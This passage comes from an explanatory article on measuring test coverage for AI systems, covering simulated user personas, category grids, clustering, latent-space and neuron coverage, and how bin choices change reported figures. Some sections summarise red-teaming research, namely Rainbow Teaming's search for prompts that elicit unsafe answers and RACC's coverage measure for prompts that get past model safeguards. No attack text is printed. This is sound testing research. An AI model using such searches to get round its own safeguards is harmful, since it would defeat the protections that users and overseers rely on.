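Merging profiles can only reduce the spread or leave it unchanged. Suppose the second-worst profile had a success rate of 55% and the second-best 65% (again, invented figures), and all profiles had equally many conversations. Merging the two worst would raise the bottom figure from 51.2% to 53.1%, and merging the two best would lower the top figure from 67.0% to 66.0%. Together, the two merges would reduce the spread from 15.8 points to 12.9. Splitting a profile can only increase the spread or leave it unchanged, so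 a tester can make an agent look more or less sensitive to its users by changing the number of profiles.

The success rate also depends on which model plays the user. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) varied only this model on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves the customers of a shop or an airline. The same agent's success rate on the 115 shop tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. The persona did not change, yet this 9-point gap is more than half the spread that Khedar and colleagues found between profiles.

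### Whether more personas mean more variety

Khedar and colleagues count about 6 trillion possible configurations, combining three levels for each trait and emotion, the demographic facts and four styles of opening message. Their 64,698 conversations could cover at most one in 92 million of them. But this fraction is as poor a measure of the tests' variety as the claim that all eight profiles were covered, because two configurations can produce almost the same conversation.

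Adding detail to personas can make them behave more alike. Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, call this *persona manifold collapse*. They started with personas defined only by age and gender, then added education, decision style and background one at a time. Each persona answered the same questions about its tastes and attitudes. They averaged the model's internal representations of each persona's answers and measured how far apart these averages were.

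| Attributes in the persona | Average distance between personas (Qwen-72B-Vision-Instruct) |
|---|---|
| Age, gender | 14.38 |
| + education | 7.55 |
| + decision style | 6.33 |
| + background | 5.90 |

When the description grew from 15 tokens (word fragments) to about 2,050 but the attributes stayed the same, the distance hardly changed, so longer text was not the cause. The number of attributes mattered less in models without instruction training. The base version of the same model lost 35% of its distance, compared with 59% for the instruction-trained version.

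Bhattacharyya and colleagues also compared the personas' answers, since distance between internal representations is not the same as difference in behaviour. They checked whether personas disagreed when the demographic groups they represent disagree strongly in real surveys. The correlations ran from −0.37 to 0.30, depending on the model and the topic. This test is somewhat harsh, because using only pairs of groups that disagree strongly narrows the range of disagreement, which tends to weaken a correlation. But a prediction task points the same way. Personas with only an age and a gender were right 70% of the time about whether a marketing email would do well, compared with 59% for detailed customer profiles.

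Newer models can follow a detailed persona when a situation calls for it. *AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave models profiles with hundreds of attributes and tasks in which one or more should matter. For example, a vegan persona might have to order dinner, with no mention of veganism in the task. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, acted in character on 84.7% of tasks. Weaker models did worse when a task tested several traits. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, passed 72.1% of single-trait tasks but 40.8% of multi-trait tasks. This drop doesn't show that the model follows each trait less reliably when there are several, since three independent traits at 72.1% each would all hold only 37% of the time.

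The two results are compatible. A model simulating customers can order the right dinner for a vegan and still make every customer equally polite and patient. For a test of a support assistant, that uniformity is usually the worse problem.

How testers generate personas also matters. In *Persona Generators*, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) argue that a set of personas for stress tests should span the range of possible users instead of matching how common each kind is. They used an automated search to improve a program that writes personas, rewarding variety. They then compared 100 personas from each of several methods with 1,000 real people's answers to a personality questionnaire.

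| Source of personas | Share of the range of real answers covered |
|---|---|
| Name only | 28.1% |
| Nemotron (based on US population statistics) | 51.5% |
| Evolved program | 62.9% |
| Other real people | 91.1% |

In a separate test, 25 personas of each kind reacted to a meal-delivery plan. The evolved personas raised 77% of the problems that any method found, and the name-only personas raised 16%. Yet a language model rated the name-only personas' reactions as the most plausible. A tester who checks only whether each simulated user seems believable could therefore choose the set that finds the fewest problems.

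### Coverage of real behaviour

Simulated users tend to be too easy to serve. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models, all playing customers in τ-bench. The models were more cooperative and more uniform. They gave all their information at the start, and when the agent made a mistake, they adapted without complaining. Agents succeeded more often with them than with people. On a 0-to-100 index of similarity to human users, the best model scored 76.0, while people compared with other people scored 92.7.

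Most of that index compares averages, so that part doesn't measure variety. If half of real customers asked no questions and half asked four, simulated customers who all asked two would get a perfect score on that feature.

One remedy is to make the simulated users difficult. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) describes simulated users who ask for services that don't exist, wander off the subject, become impatient, and send incomplete messages. Leading agents did significantly worse with these users, even though the users still supplied everything the agents needed for the task. The researchers chose the four behaviours by hand, so the result shows that the agents have weaknesses, but not how often real customers would expose them.

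*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) instead measures coverage against records of real conversations. The researchers describe each conversation by 19 features of the user's messages, such as their length and how often the user pushes back. They then compute two averages: the distance from each real user to the nearest persona, and the distance from each persona to the nearest real user. If E is the sum of the two and D is the average distance between two real users, then

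coverage = 1 − E ÷ 2D

with a minimum of 0. Unlike coverage in the sense of a share of cells, this needs no bins, and a persona label counts for nothing unless the behaviour differs.

Suppose the only feature is average words per message, and three real customers average 4, 10 and 40, so D is 24. A tester tests all three available personas, "angry", "confused" and "polite", and so covers 100% of the labels. If the model playing them averages 50, 52 and 54 words, the real customers are on average 32 words from the nearest persona, and the personas are on average 12 words from the nearest customer. Their sum, E, is 44, and coverage is 0.08. If the personas averaged 5, 12 and 35 words, coverage would be 0.89.

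The measured figures show similar contrasts. In the table, "prompted" personas came from asking a model for ten different personas, and "evolved" personas came from a persona-writing program that a search had improved.

| Users | Shop customers | Programmers | General chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default simulator | 0.046 | 0.574 | 0.002 |
| Ten prompted personas | 0.100 | 0.347 | 0.000 |
| Ten evolved personas | 0.602 | 0.609 | 0.533 |
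| Real people | 0.614 | 0.694 | 0.700 |

Asking for ten personas barely improved the coverage score for shop customers and worsened it for programmers, probably because some of the personas didn't behave like any real programmer. The evolved personas came close to the human score in two of the three settings. The comparison for shop customers favors them, however, because the human groups had only three conversations per task and the simulated groups had ten. The search also used this score to choose among programs, so the evolved personas were partly selected for scoring well. As independent evidence, people who read the conversations without knowing who had written them judged the evolved personas to be human 80.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for real customers and 46.5% for the default simulator.

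This score averages the distances, whereas the covering radius depends on the real input farthest from any test. A small group of customers who behave like none of the personas would therefore hardly lower the score.

### Checking personas against people

Simulated users can resemble real ones without accurately predicting how an agent will do with them. Seshadri and colleagues chose 18 shop tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, which were set by how often the agent succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. The agent's average success rate was 50% in those runs, by design, and 45.2% with real customers in the United States. These overall averages were fairly close, but the rates at each difficulty level differed by about 15 points on average. On tasks that the agent had always failed with the simulated customer, it succeeded with 30.8% of real customers. On tasks where it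 had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded with 39.0% of them.

Some of the gap on the hardest tasks arises because the researchers used the same runs to set the difficulty levels and to make the comparison. CMiLBench has the same problem. A task with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about a third of the time.

A stricter check is whether a persona predicts what the person it describes would do. *PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tested how well models could use the backgrounds and attitudes of 1,000 real people to predict each person's answers about sharing data. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 40.4% of the time, compared with 36.3% when given no information about the person. *PrivacySim* also grouped people by two continuous scores, concern about privacy and experience with AI. Averaged over four models, accuracy ranged from 36.5% for experienced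 users with little concern to 42.4% for concerned users with moderate experience. A tester who validated the personas only on the second group would overestimate how well they work for the first.

Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *What Would GPT Click*, compared where simulated participants and 3,431 real ones would click on a web page, app screen or diagram. The clicks differed significantly in 53% of tasks, and more specific personas did not help much. The researchers work for a company that runs a user-research platform, so they have a commercial interest in this result, but it agrees with the other studies.

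Khedar and colleagues have not yet had people judge how realistic their simulated users are, so their 15.8-point spread shows only that the agents respond to the instructions in the profiles. Showing that budget-conscious customers are harder to serve would require real ones to attempt the same tasks.

### Failures where two traits meet

Even with realistic users, a tester who looks at one trait at a time can miss a serious problem. Suppose the support company runs 400 conversations, sorts them by how patient the customer is and by how clearly the customer states the request, and requires a pass rate of at least 80% in every bin.

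| | Clear request | Vague request | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 209/220 = 95% | 76/80 = 95% | 285/300 = 95% |
| Impatient | 76/80 = 95% | 8/20 = 40% | 84/100 = 84% |
| All customers | 285/300 = 95% | 84/100 = 84% | 369/400 = 92% |

All four single-trait bins meet the requirement, but the assistant fails 60% of impatient customers with vague requests. Perhaps it asks several questions to clarify a vague request, and impatient customers leave before it finishes. The cell has only 20 tests, but the 95% Wilson interval for its pass rate, 22% to 61%, is entirely below 80%.

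A list of named profiles could hide this failure completely. If the company tested only an impatient customer who writes clearly and a patient one who writes vaguely, it would cover every level of both traits but miss the combination that fails. Longer lists can have the same gap. Eight fixed profiles can't fully cover even one pair of traits with three levels each, because the pair has nine combinations.

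Khedar and colleagues' results contain a milder case. They varied how users phrased the opening request separately from the persona.

| Goal achievement | Simple request | Vague request | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech-savvy | 72.1% | 54.8% | 17.3 points |
| Budget-conscious | 58.4% | 39.1% | 19.3 points |
| Error-prone | 61.2% | 36.5% | 24.7 points |

Error-prone users with vague requests succeeded 36.5% of the time, but the rate would have been about 44% if vagueness lowered every persona's success rate by about the same amount. The persona with the lowest success rate also changes, from budget-conscious on simple requests to error-prone on vague ones. Both results conflict with the paper's description of the effects of persona and phrasing as additive.

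Fairness researchers look for the same pattern in groups of people. A system can treat men and women equally, and older and younger people equally, while treating older women badly. They call this *fairness gerrymandering*, after drawing voting districts to favour one side. Seshadri and colleagues' study with real customers comes close to an example. It recruited White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English in three age groups. The last column combines the two groups of speakers, weighted by the approximate number of participants.

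| Age | Standard American English | African American Vernacular English | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 45% |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 46% |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% | 45% |

A company that divided these customers only by age would conclude that age makes no difference. Dividing them only by dialect would show an 11-point gap, but would miss that the gap is 19 points among the oldest customers. The evidence for a large gap in that group is good (p = 0.001). The evidence that the gap grows with age is weaker, because only 22 of the older participants spoke African American Vernacular English, and each completed four tasks. If every conversation were independent, chance alone would make the gaps in the youngest and oldest groups differ by at least this much about one time in five.

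Checking more intersections makes this problem worse. Khedar and colleagues' 12 behavioural traits have 594 pairs of levels, such as low patience with high assertiveness, and 5,940 combinations of three. T-way methods can feasibly cover all the pairs, but judging each pair separately risks false alarms. Even if the agent did equally well with everyone, testing each pair at the 5% significance level would flag about 30 of the 594. The company can reduce false alarms by naming the combinations it worries about in advance and, as with cuts, confirming any others that are flagged on new tests.

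## Dividing inputs that have no natural scale

Paraphrase distance, human completion time and patience are scales that testers can divide into bins, but no single scale covers everything people might ask a chatbot or every scene a car's camera might record. To measure coverage of such inputs, testers can list categories by hand, group the inputs with an algorithm, train a second model to describe them, or examine what happens inside the system under test. Each method has settings that largely determine the coverage result.

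### Category grids

The simplest way to divide such inputs is with a grid of categories. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) used one to search for prompts that lead language models to give unsafe answers. One side of the grid had ten risk categories, such as fraud or self-harm, and the other had ten styles of request, such as slang or role play. In each of the 100 cells, the search kept only the prompt whose answer a judging model ranked most unsafe. Coverage therefore depends on the two lists, which the researchers fixed in advance.

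One search for trivia questions that a model gets wrong used a grid of 400 cells, made from ten topics, four question words (who, what, when and where) and ten bins for question length, from 24 to 96 characters. If the bins are equally wide, each spans 7.2 characters. The search covered 97% of the cells, compared with 90% for a simpler method that wrote every question from scratch. The simpler method left about 40 cells empty, particularly among short questions. If all 40 were in the two shortest bins, dropping those bins and starting the scale at about 38 characters would have raised its coverage to 100%.

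A covered cell didn't always contain a failure, because the search could store an unsuccessful question in an empty cell as a starting point for later attempts.

The categories in the grid of risks and styles also overlap, so the grid isn't a partition. A prompt about stealing card numbers online could count as either fraud or cybercrime. The search chose a cell first and then had a model write a prompt for it, so the label gives only the intended category. Nearly identical prompts can therefore fill several cells. Samvelyan and colleagues used a filter to discard new prompts that were too similar to the ones they came from. A grid can be full with or without this filter. Removing it raised the share of successful prompts from 92% to 99%, but it also raised a score for similarity between prompts from 0.42 to 0.79, on a scale from 0 to 1.

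### Clusters of failures

A tester without a list of categories can have an algorithm group similar inputs. Sorokin, Vasilev and Pasini (2026), in *DeepTest Tool Competition 2026*, did this to compare four tools for testing an assistant that answers questions about a car's manual. Each tool wrote questions that a driver might ask, and a test failed if the assistant left out a relevant safety warning. The organizers then measured how much of the range of failures each tool had found:

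1. They pooled the failing questions from all the tools.
2. They grouped these questions with k-means, an algorithm that places *k* centres among the points and assigns each point to the nearest centre.
3. They chose *k* with the silhouette method. If *a* is a point's average distance to the rest of its own cluster, and *b* its average distance to the nearest other cluster, its silhouette is (b − a) ÷ max(a, b). The method usually picks the *k* with the highest average silhouette.
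4. They calculated the share of clusters in which each tool had at least one failure.

They repeated the clustering ten times because k-means can give different clusters from different starting points. The figure still depends on the number of clusters and on which tools took part.

Suppose the customer-support company uses two tools. One finds failures about refunds, deliveries and passwords, and the other finds failures about refunds and invoices. If each topic forms a cluster, the tools cover 75% and 50% of the four clusters. If the algorithm makes only two clusters, one for payments and one for everything else, they cover 100% and 50%. If a third tool finds failures about discounts and warranties, there are six topics, and with one cluster per topic the original tools' coverage drops to 50% and 33%, even though the tools haven't changed. Failures that no tool finds don't form clusters,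 so they don't lower any tool's coverage, and a tool evaluated alone gets 100% if it finds at least one failure.

The table shows the competition's results, averaged over eight combinations of assistant, manual and language model. In the random baseline, a language model wrote questions about randomly chosen warnings. The overall score is the mean of the failure rate, the failure coverage and the share of the manual's warnings that the tool got the assistant to omit.

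| Tool | Failure rate | Failure coverage | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 42.5% | 83.5% | 0.59 |
| Exida | 57.1% | 78.8% | 0.57 |
| Warnless | 43.4% | 80.8% | 0.55 |
| Random baseline | 28.1% | 85.4% | 0.51 |
| CRISP | 28.4% | 66.9% | 0.44 |

The random baseline had the highest coverage and the lowest failure rate. One likely reason is that some tools return to warnings that have already produced failures, while random selection draws from the whole manual.

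Coverage varied more than any other measure. When BMW's own assistant ran on GPT-5-Chat, CRISP covered 91% of the clusters with one manual, ranking first, and 60% with the other, ranking last. Its failure rate hardly changed (35% and 38%), and it caused the assistant to omit the same share of warnings with both manuals. Sorokin and colleagues don't state how many clusters the silhouette method chose, so readers can't tell whether CRISP missed one large group of failures or many small ones.

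### Learned latent spaces

Clustering the failures can only compare the tools with each other. To measure coverage of all inputs, including those that pass, some researchers train a separate model, usually a *variational autoencoder*, on the same data as the system under test. One neural network, the encoder, compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and a second, the decoder, rebuilds the image from them. Each position in the list is a dimension of the *latent space*, and testers can divide each dimension into bins like any other continuous dimension.

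Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, call their version *manifold combination coverage*. They divide each of *d* latent dimensions into *k* bins, so that each bin holds an equal share of the training data, and calculate

Coverage = number of cells that contain a test ÷ kᵈ

In one example with *d* = 2 and *k* = 10, 45 images of handwritten digits cover 34 of the 100 cells. The researchers had deliberately left out all 2s and 6s. When they ran points from the empty cells through the decoder, it produced some of the missing digits. A tester can therefore see what kind of input is missing, which is an advantage over clusters of failures.

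The settings *k* and *d* largely determine the coverage figure. To suit their testing budget, Byun and colleagues used seven dimensions with five or six bins each in their experiments, which gives 78,125 or 279,936 cells. Even if every test landed in a different cell, 10,000 tests could cover at most 12.8% of the cells with five bins per dimension, or 3.6% with six.

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023), in *Input Distribution Coverage*, criticized an earlier, shorter account of this method. Covering every cell is impossible on some datasets, where they put the number of cells at around 10⁸¹. Some cells combine values that practically never occur together, and the encoder assigns a cell to any input, even one that looks nothing like the training data. Their alternative has five steps:

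1. A detector discards tests that are too unlike the training data.
2. The encoder turns each remaining test into a list of numbers.
3. The tester drops *noise dimensions*, which barely change from one input to another.
4. The tester divides the other dimensions into bins that should each hold an equal share of the data.
5. The tester calculates t-way coverage over the combinations of bins that are feasible.

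The tester decides what is feasible by choosing a target density, such as 95% or 99.99%. In a space with many dimensions, most of the data lies in a shell around the centre, and the target sets how much of the data the shell must contain. Tests outside the shell don't count, nor do combinations of bins that don't overlap it. Dola and colleagues suggest a higher target for critical systems.

They demonstrate the method with four images of simple shapes. The detector rejects one image, which is completely black. Five of the encoder's ten dimensions are noise, and the other five have four bins each. The three remaining tests reach 11 of the 20 bins, a 1-way coverage of 55%. The next table shows the highest coverage that three tests could reach under other settings, assuming that all combinations are feasible.

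| Bins per dimension | Single bins (t = 1) | Pairs of bins (t = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15/20 = 75% | 30/160 = 19% |
| 10 | 15/50 = 30% | 30/1,000 = 3% |

Keeping the noise dimensions would also limit coverage to 75%. Their values stay close to zero, so no input would reach the two outer bins of any of them, and ten of the 40 bins would stay empty.

The choice of encoder is also a setting, because two encoders trained on the same images can arrange them differently. Dola and colleagues found that their measure could use several kinds of encoder to detect variety in the tests, and that it rose with the number of tests that revealed faults. Their evidence, like that of Byun and colleagues, comes from images.

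### Neuron and surprise coverage

Testers with access to a neural network can also use its activity to define cells. A network consists of many units called neurons, each outputting a number for every input. *Neuron coverage*, which dates from 2017, is the share of neurons whose output goes above a chosen threshold in at least one test. The idea comes from ordinary software testing, where a test can't find a fault in a line of code it never runs.

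The choice of threshold strongly affects coverage. Byun and colleagues give the example of two networks that perform equally well. One uses an activation function whose output is always above 0, so with a threshold of 0, a single test gives it nearly 100% coverage. The other's activation function can output negative values, so the same test covers far fewer of its neurons.

*K-multisection neuron coverage*, introduced in 2018, replaces the threshold with bins. The tester records each neuron's lowest and highest output on the training data, divides this range into *k* equal sections, and calculates

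Coverage = total number of sections reached, over all neurons ÷ (k × number of neurons)

*Surprise coverage* followed in 2019. It uses a single number for each test, its surprise, which measures how much the network's activity differs from its activity on the training data. The tester divides the scale from 0 to an upper bound *U* into *n* buckets, each *U* ÷ *n* wide, and calculates

Coverage = number of buckets that contain a test ÷ n

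Suppose a neuron's outputs range from 0 to 1 on the training data, and five tests produce outputs of 0.05, 0.12, 0.31, 0.38 and 0.64. The same tests have surprise values of 0.3, 1.1, 1.7, 2.6 and 3.1. The tester uses ten buckets.

| Sections (k) | Coverage of the neuron | Upper bound (U) | Surprise coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2/2 = 100% | 2 | 3/10 = 30% |
| 5 | 3/5 = 60% | 5 | 5/10 = 50% |
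| 10 | 4/10 = 40% | 10 | 4/10 = 40% |
| 100 | 5/100 = 5% | 20 | 2/10 = 20% |

Doubling the number of sections can never raise coverage, because splitting an empty section gives two empty ones, while splitting a covered one may leave one half empty. If the upper bound is too low, the most surprising tests fall outside the scale and don't count, and if it is too high, most tests fall into the first few sections.

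In their experiments, Byun and colleagues set the number of buckets to two or three times the number of tests they wanted to select. This let the method distinguish many tests, but it also limited surprise coverage to at most 50% or 33%.

K-multisection coverage is hard to compute for large networks. A network with 100 million neurons and *k* = 100 has ten billion sections, and recording which of them a single test reached takes 1.25 gigabytes. The metric also requires every neuron's range on the training data, which is impractical to measure for a large language model.

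### The dispute over whether such coverage tracks faults

Critics have long argued that a tester can raise neuron coverage without testing anything relevant. With equal sections, a rarely reached output counts as much as a common one. Once ordinary inputs have filled the sections they can reach, the tester needs unusual inputs to fill the rest, and these are easy to make by distorting images. A related measure, *neuron boundary coverage*, requires outputs beyond any that the training data produced.

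By about 2020, several studies supported the critics. According to Byun and colleagues, Li and others attributed neuron coverage's apparent success in finding failures to the deliberately misleading images used in the tests, not to the measure itself. Harel-Canada and others used neuron coverage to generate new tests and found that higher coverage went with fewer failures and with inputs that were less natural. A third team reached a similar conclusion about generating tests.

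One reply is that these studies judged the measures on artificial inputs, and coverage might still help testers choose among realistic ones. Byun and colleagues tested this idea on nine image networks. They went through a large pool of images in random order, kept an image only if it increased coverage, and stopped at 10,000. Some had realistic flaws such as noise, but none were designed to cause errors.

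On six networks that classify digits or objects, no measure based purely on neuron outputs was meaningfully better than random selection at finding failures. On the three digit networks, 21–27% of the images selected using surprise coverage failed, compared with about 11% of random ones. Manifold combination coverage with six bins did worse than random selection on the digit networks, but it did best on three networks that steer a car, with failure rates of 40–65% compared with 16–17% for random selection. The steering tests came from different driving conditions than the training data, which probably helped any measure that favours unfamiliar inputs.

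The number of sections also affected the results unpredictably. On one steering network, k-multisection coverage gave a failure rate of 17% with 3 sections, 35% with 10 and 25% with 20, compared with 17% for random selection.

Ranking the images by how uncertain the network was about them, then testing the most uncertain ones, was much simpler and often worked better. On one digit network, this raised the failure rate from 11% to 41%, and adding any coverage measure lowered the rate. The researchers don't conclude that coverage is useless, because ranking helps only when the tester has more inputs than the budget allows, and ranking doesn't measure how thorough a set of tests is.

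Dola and colleagues use a detector to filter out unnatural inputs before calculating coverage. This addresses the objection only to the extent that the detector is accurate. A detector that rejects too much could remove rare but real inputs, as a strict paraphrase filter could.

### Whether a safety measure ignores synonyms and irrelevant prompts

The same dispute now extends to language models. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, argue that a coverage measure for safety tests should hardly change when a tester adds reworded copies of existing prompts or harmless prompts. It should rise when the tester adds prompts that get past the model's safeguards. Their own measure works in four steps:

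1. The tester runs a *calibration set* of 100 harmful prompts through the model and records the activity in its middle layers.
2. A standard technique, principal component analysis, finds the 64 directions in which this activity varies most.
3. For each test prompt *x*, the tester calculates its position along each direction, fⱼ(x) = vⱼ · (h(x) − μ₀). Here h(x) is the model's activity, μ₀ is the average activity on the calibration set, and vⱼ is direction *j*.
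4. The tester turns these positions into six coverage figures.

One of the six applies the idea of k-multisection coverage to directions instead of neurons. The tester divides each direction into *K* bins, ten by default, and calculates

Intensity coverage = total number of bins reached, over all directions ÷ (K × number of directions)

Another coverage figure uses k-means to sort the calibration prompts into *M* clusters, 32 by default. Coverage is the share of clusters that are the nearest cluster to at least one test. With 100 calibration prompts, each cluster contains only about three prompts on average. The other four figures count directions, pairs of directions or clusters that meet a threshold or ranking criterion.

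Wei and colleagues tested the measure on three small open models, Vicuna 7B, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They started with a set of harmful prompts and added the same number of prompts of four kinds. The table gives the average percentage change in the six RACC figures and in five older neuron-based measures, using prompts from two public collections.

| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | Neurons, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neurons, ORBench |
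|---|---|---|---|---|
| New harmful prompts | +5.8% | +8.8% | +11.0% | +7.9% |
| Reworded copies | +1.7% | +7.8% | +6.7% | +21.7% |
| Harmless prompts | +0.8% | +21.6% | +2.7% | +43.3% |
| Successful attacks | +7.7% | +9.6% | +17.9% | +12.9% |

Adding harmless prompts, which do nothing to test safety, raised the neuron measures most. This supports the older criticism, since ordinary requests about cooking or grammar activate neurons that a list of harmful requests does not. The harmless prompts had little effect on RACC coverage. Rewording prompts with synonyms had a larger unwanted effect, raising coverage on ORBench about 60% as much as new harmful prompts did.

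The difference matters when a tester uses coverage to choose tests. In one experiment, researchers ranked batches of prompts by how much coverage they added, using a pool in which half the prompts were reworded copies or harmless. When they selected half the batches from SorryBench, 75% of the selected prompts were valid with the three RACC figures for single directions and 25% with the neuron measures. The neuron measures did worse than the 50% expected from random selection.

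RACC's figures still depend heavily on its settings. Wei and colleagues calculated coverage for the same SorryBench prompts on Vicuna under several of them.

| What the tester counts | Setting | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Bins along each direction | 5, 10 or 20 bins | 82.5%, 77.6% or 63.7% |
| Clusters | 16, 32 or 64 clusters | 95.3%, 78.1% or 79.3% |
| Directions above a threshold | Threshold of 3, 5 or 8 | 71.9%, 52.0% or 20.3% |
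| Pairs of directions above a threshold | Threshold of 1.5, 2.5 or 4 | 77.3%, 31.6% or 14.5% |

One set of prompts can have a coverage of 14.5% or 95.3%, depending on how the prompts are divided. Going from 32 to 64 clusters raised coverage slightly, which can happen because k-means draws new clusters instead of splitting the old ones.

Wei and colleagues describe the measure as robust because comparisons between kinds of prompt come out the same under every setting. Their figures support this for harmless prompts, which rarely add much coverage, but not for successful attacks. With 5, 10 or 20 bins, attacks raised intensity coverage on SorryBench by 0.5%, 0.9% and 2.1%, while ordinary harmful prompts raised it by 7.6%, 4.4% and 4.5%. The ORBench results show the same pattern, although Wei and colleagues write that attacks consistently add more. RACC therefore seems fairly good at filtering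 out irrelevant prompts, but there is weaker evidence that it gives more coverage to the prompts most likely to expose a failure.

The choice of calibration prompts also affects coverage. When the researchers drew the calibration set from two categories of harm and the tests from two others, the average RACC figure was 25% lower than when both came from the same categories. They take this as a sign that the measure responds to the kinds of harm the tester cares about. It also means that the calibration set defines full coverage. If a tester leaves self-harm out of it, tests with no prompts about self-harm could still reach every cell.

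## Checking and reporting how far a claim depends on the bins

The support company could advertise its assistant with "full coverage, 93.5% pass", and both figures would be correct. They come from dividing paraphrase distance into three bins, with cuts at 0.1 and 0.3, and averaging the bins' pass rates. The company can find out how much its claim depends on these bins in five steps:

1. It chooses the bins before it sees any results, along with the range, the minimum number of tests per bin and the weights, and writes down its reasons.
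2. It stores the exact distance and result of every test, not just the totals for each bin.
3. It recalculates the figures with finer, coarser and shifted bins.
4. It varies the range, the minimum number of tests and the weights.
5. It reports the lowest and highest figures it found next to the main one.

None of the recalculation needs new tests.

### Choosing the bins in advance

A tester who has already seen the failures can easily choose bin boundaries that make the system look good, even without meaning to. Researchers in psychology and medicine guard against this with *preregistration*, publicly committing to a method before collecting data. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) argues that people who run behavioural experiments on AI systems should also preregister them. Vaccaro says preregistration matters more for cheap experiments, because a researcher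 can try hundreds of versions and publish only the one that worked. This was a reply to the objection that preregistration makes little sense for an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds.

Researchers could also try several versions and then register the winning one. Vaccaro's template therefore includes a question about how many versions they tried in pilot tests, although a dishonest researcher could lie about that too. The template allows plans that depend on early results if the researcher states the rule beforehand. For example, the company could commit to writing more wordings for any bin with fewer than 30 tests.

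Even when an algorithm chooses the cuts, they depend on which algorithm someone picked. In *Impact of Discretization Noise of the Dependent variable on Machine Learning Classifiers*, Rajbahadur, Wang and colleagues (2022) used three common rules to divide the times that Linux patches took to be accepted into "fast" and "slow". The cut fell at 1.31 days with the median, at 0.06 days (about an hour and a half) with a clustering method, and at 9.48 days with a regression tree. A patch accepted after two days is therefore slow under the first two rules but fast under the third.

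Binning also discards information, so the company should keep the exact distances. If it stored only the totals for its three bins, it could merge the bins but not split them, and nobody could discover the gap above 0.8.

### The number of bins and the position of the cuts

Geographers call this the *modifiable areal unit problem* and have studied it since 1934, because they often have to work with averages for districts whose borders could have been drawn differently. Wong (2004), in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem (MAUP)*, divides it into a scale effect, which comes from using larger or smaller areas, and a zoning effect, which comes from drawing the borders elsewhere.

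In Wong's example, 69.2% of Washington, D.C.'s residents were not white. The average share was 72.4% across the city's 188 census tracts, 71.8% across 433 smaller block groups, and 56.1% across 27 postal code areas. These averages count every area equally, just as a cell-averaged pass rate counts every cell equally. If Wong had weighted the areas by population, all three averages should have been near 69%.

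The block groups lie inside the tracts, so the small difference between those two averages is a pure scale effect. Wong treats the large difference between tracts and postal code areas as a zoning effect, but there are also far fewer postal code areas than tracts. UCGIS's *Problems of Scale and Zoning*, an entry in a reference work on geographic information, uses a stricter definition, under which two divisions differ by zoning only if they have the same number of areas.

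The company can separate the effect of the number of bins from the effect of the position of the cuts in the same way. To change only the number of bins, it splits existing bins and keeps all the old cuts. Going from five equal bins to ten lowers the cell-averaged pass rate by less than a point and raises the worst-cell failure rate by 12 points. To change only the position of the cuts, it keeps the number of bins fixed. Across the 35 ways to divide the scale into four bins that all contain tests, using cuts at multiples of 0.1, the cell-averaged rate ranges from 69.3% to 94.5% and the worst-cell failure rate from 16% to 60%. For the cell-averaged rate, the position of the cuts matters far more than the number of bins. A company that only compared five bins with ten would wrongly conclude that its average was stable.

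Shifting all the cuts by half a bin is a quick way to test how much a result depends on their position. With five equal bins, this moves the cuts from 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The cell-averaged rate drops from 83.2% to 80.4%, and the worst-cell failure rate rises from 48% to 60%. The shift also leaves a half-width bin at each end, making six bins in total. Lee, Rogers and Soifer (2025), in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem in Political Science*, avoid this in their simulations by treating a square map as a globe, so that areas pushed off one edge continue at the opposite one. A distance scale can't wrap around this way because its two ends are opposite extremes.

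Lee and colleagues scattered random data over a grid of 10,000 squares, grouped the squares into larger blocks, and compared the statistical results between pairs of groupings. Whether a relationship was significant differed in nearly a third of the pairs in one setting, and in more than a tenth even in the most consistent setting. Getting the same result with one alternative set of bins is therefore weak evidence that the result is stable.

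One remedy is to repeat the analysis with many alternative bins. *Geographic distribution of vestibular schwannomas in West Scotland between 2000-2015*, a study of a rare tumour, used ten health service zones. The researchers redrew them at random 200 times to check whether the results depended on the borders. Such checks are unusual. *Incorporating geography into a new generalized theoretical and statistical framework* cites a review in which only about 1% of publications that used data grouped by area acknowledged that results can depend on how the areas are drawn.

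Lee and colleagues think it is even better to have a reason for choosing one division. To test a theory that violence depends on which party runs a town, a researcher should compare towns, and results for other kinds of area don't matter. Likewise, if the company hands every wording beyond 0.8 to a human, it has a good reason to cut there, but no such reason to cut at 0.1 and 0.3. Smaller units aren't automatically more valid, since they can add variation unrelated to the question.

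### The spread for the 600 tests

The company can choose whether to cut the scale at each of nine multiples of 0.1, which gives 2⁹ = 512 possible divisions. The table compares the ranges from the divisions in earlier sections with the ranges across all 512. A bin passes if the assistant passed at least 80% of the tests in it.

| Figure | Divisions shown earlier | All 512 divisions |
|---|---|---|
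| Pooled pass rate | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| Pass rate weighted by real use | 92.3–93.4% | 92.2–94.7% |
| Cell-averaged pass rate | 69.3–94.5% | 65.5–95.8% |
| Worst-cell failure rate | 16–60% | 5–60% |
| Share of tested cells passed | 50–100% | 33–100% |
| Coverage, at least 1 test per bin | 80–100% | 33–100% |
| Coverage, at least 30 tests per bin | 50–100% | 17–100% |

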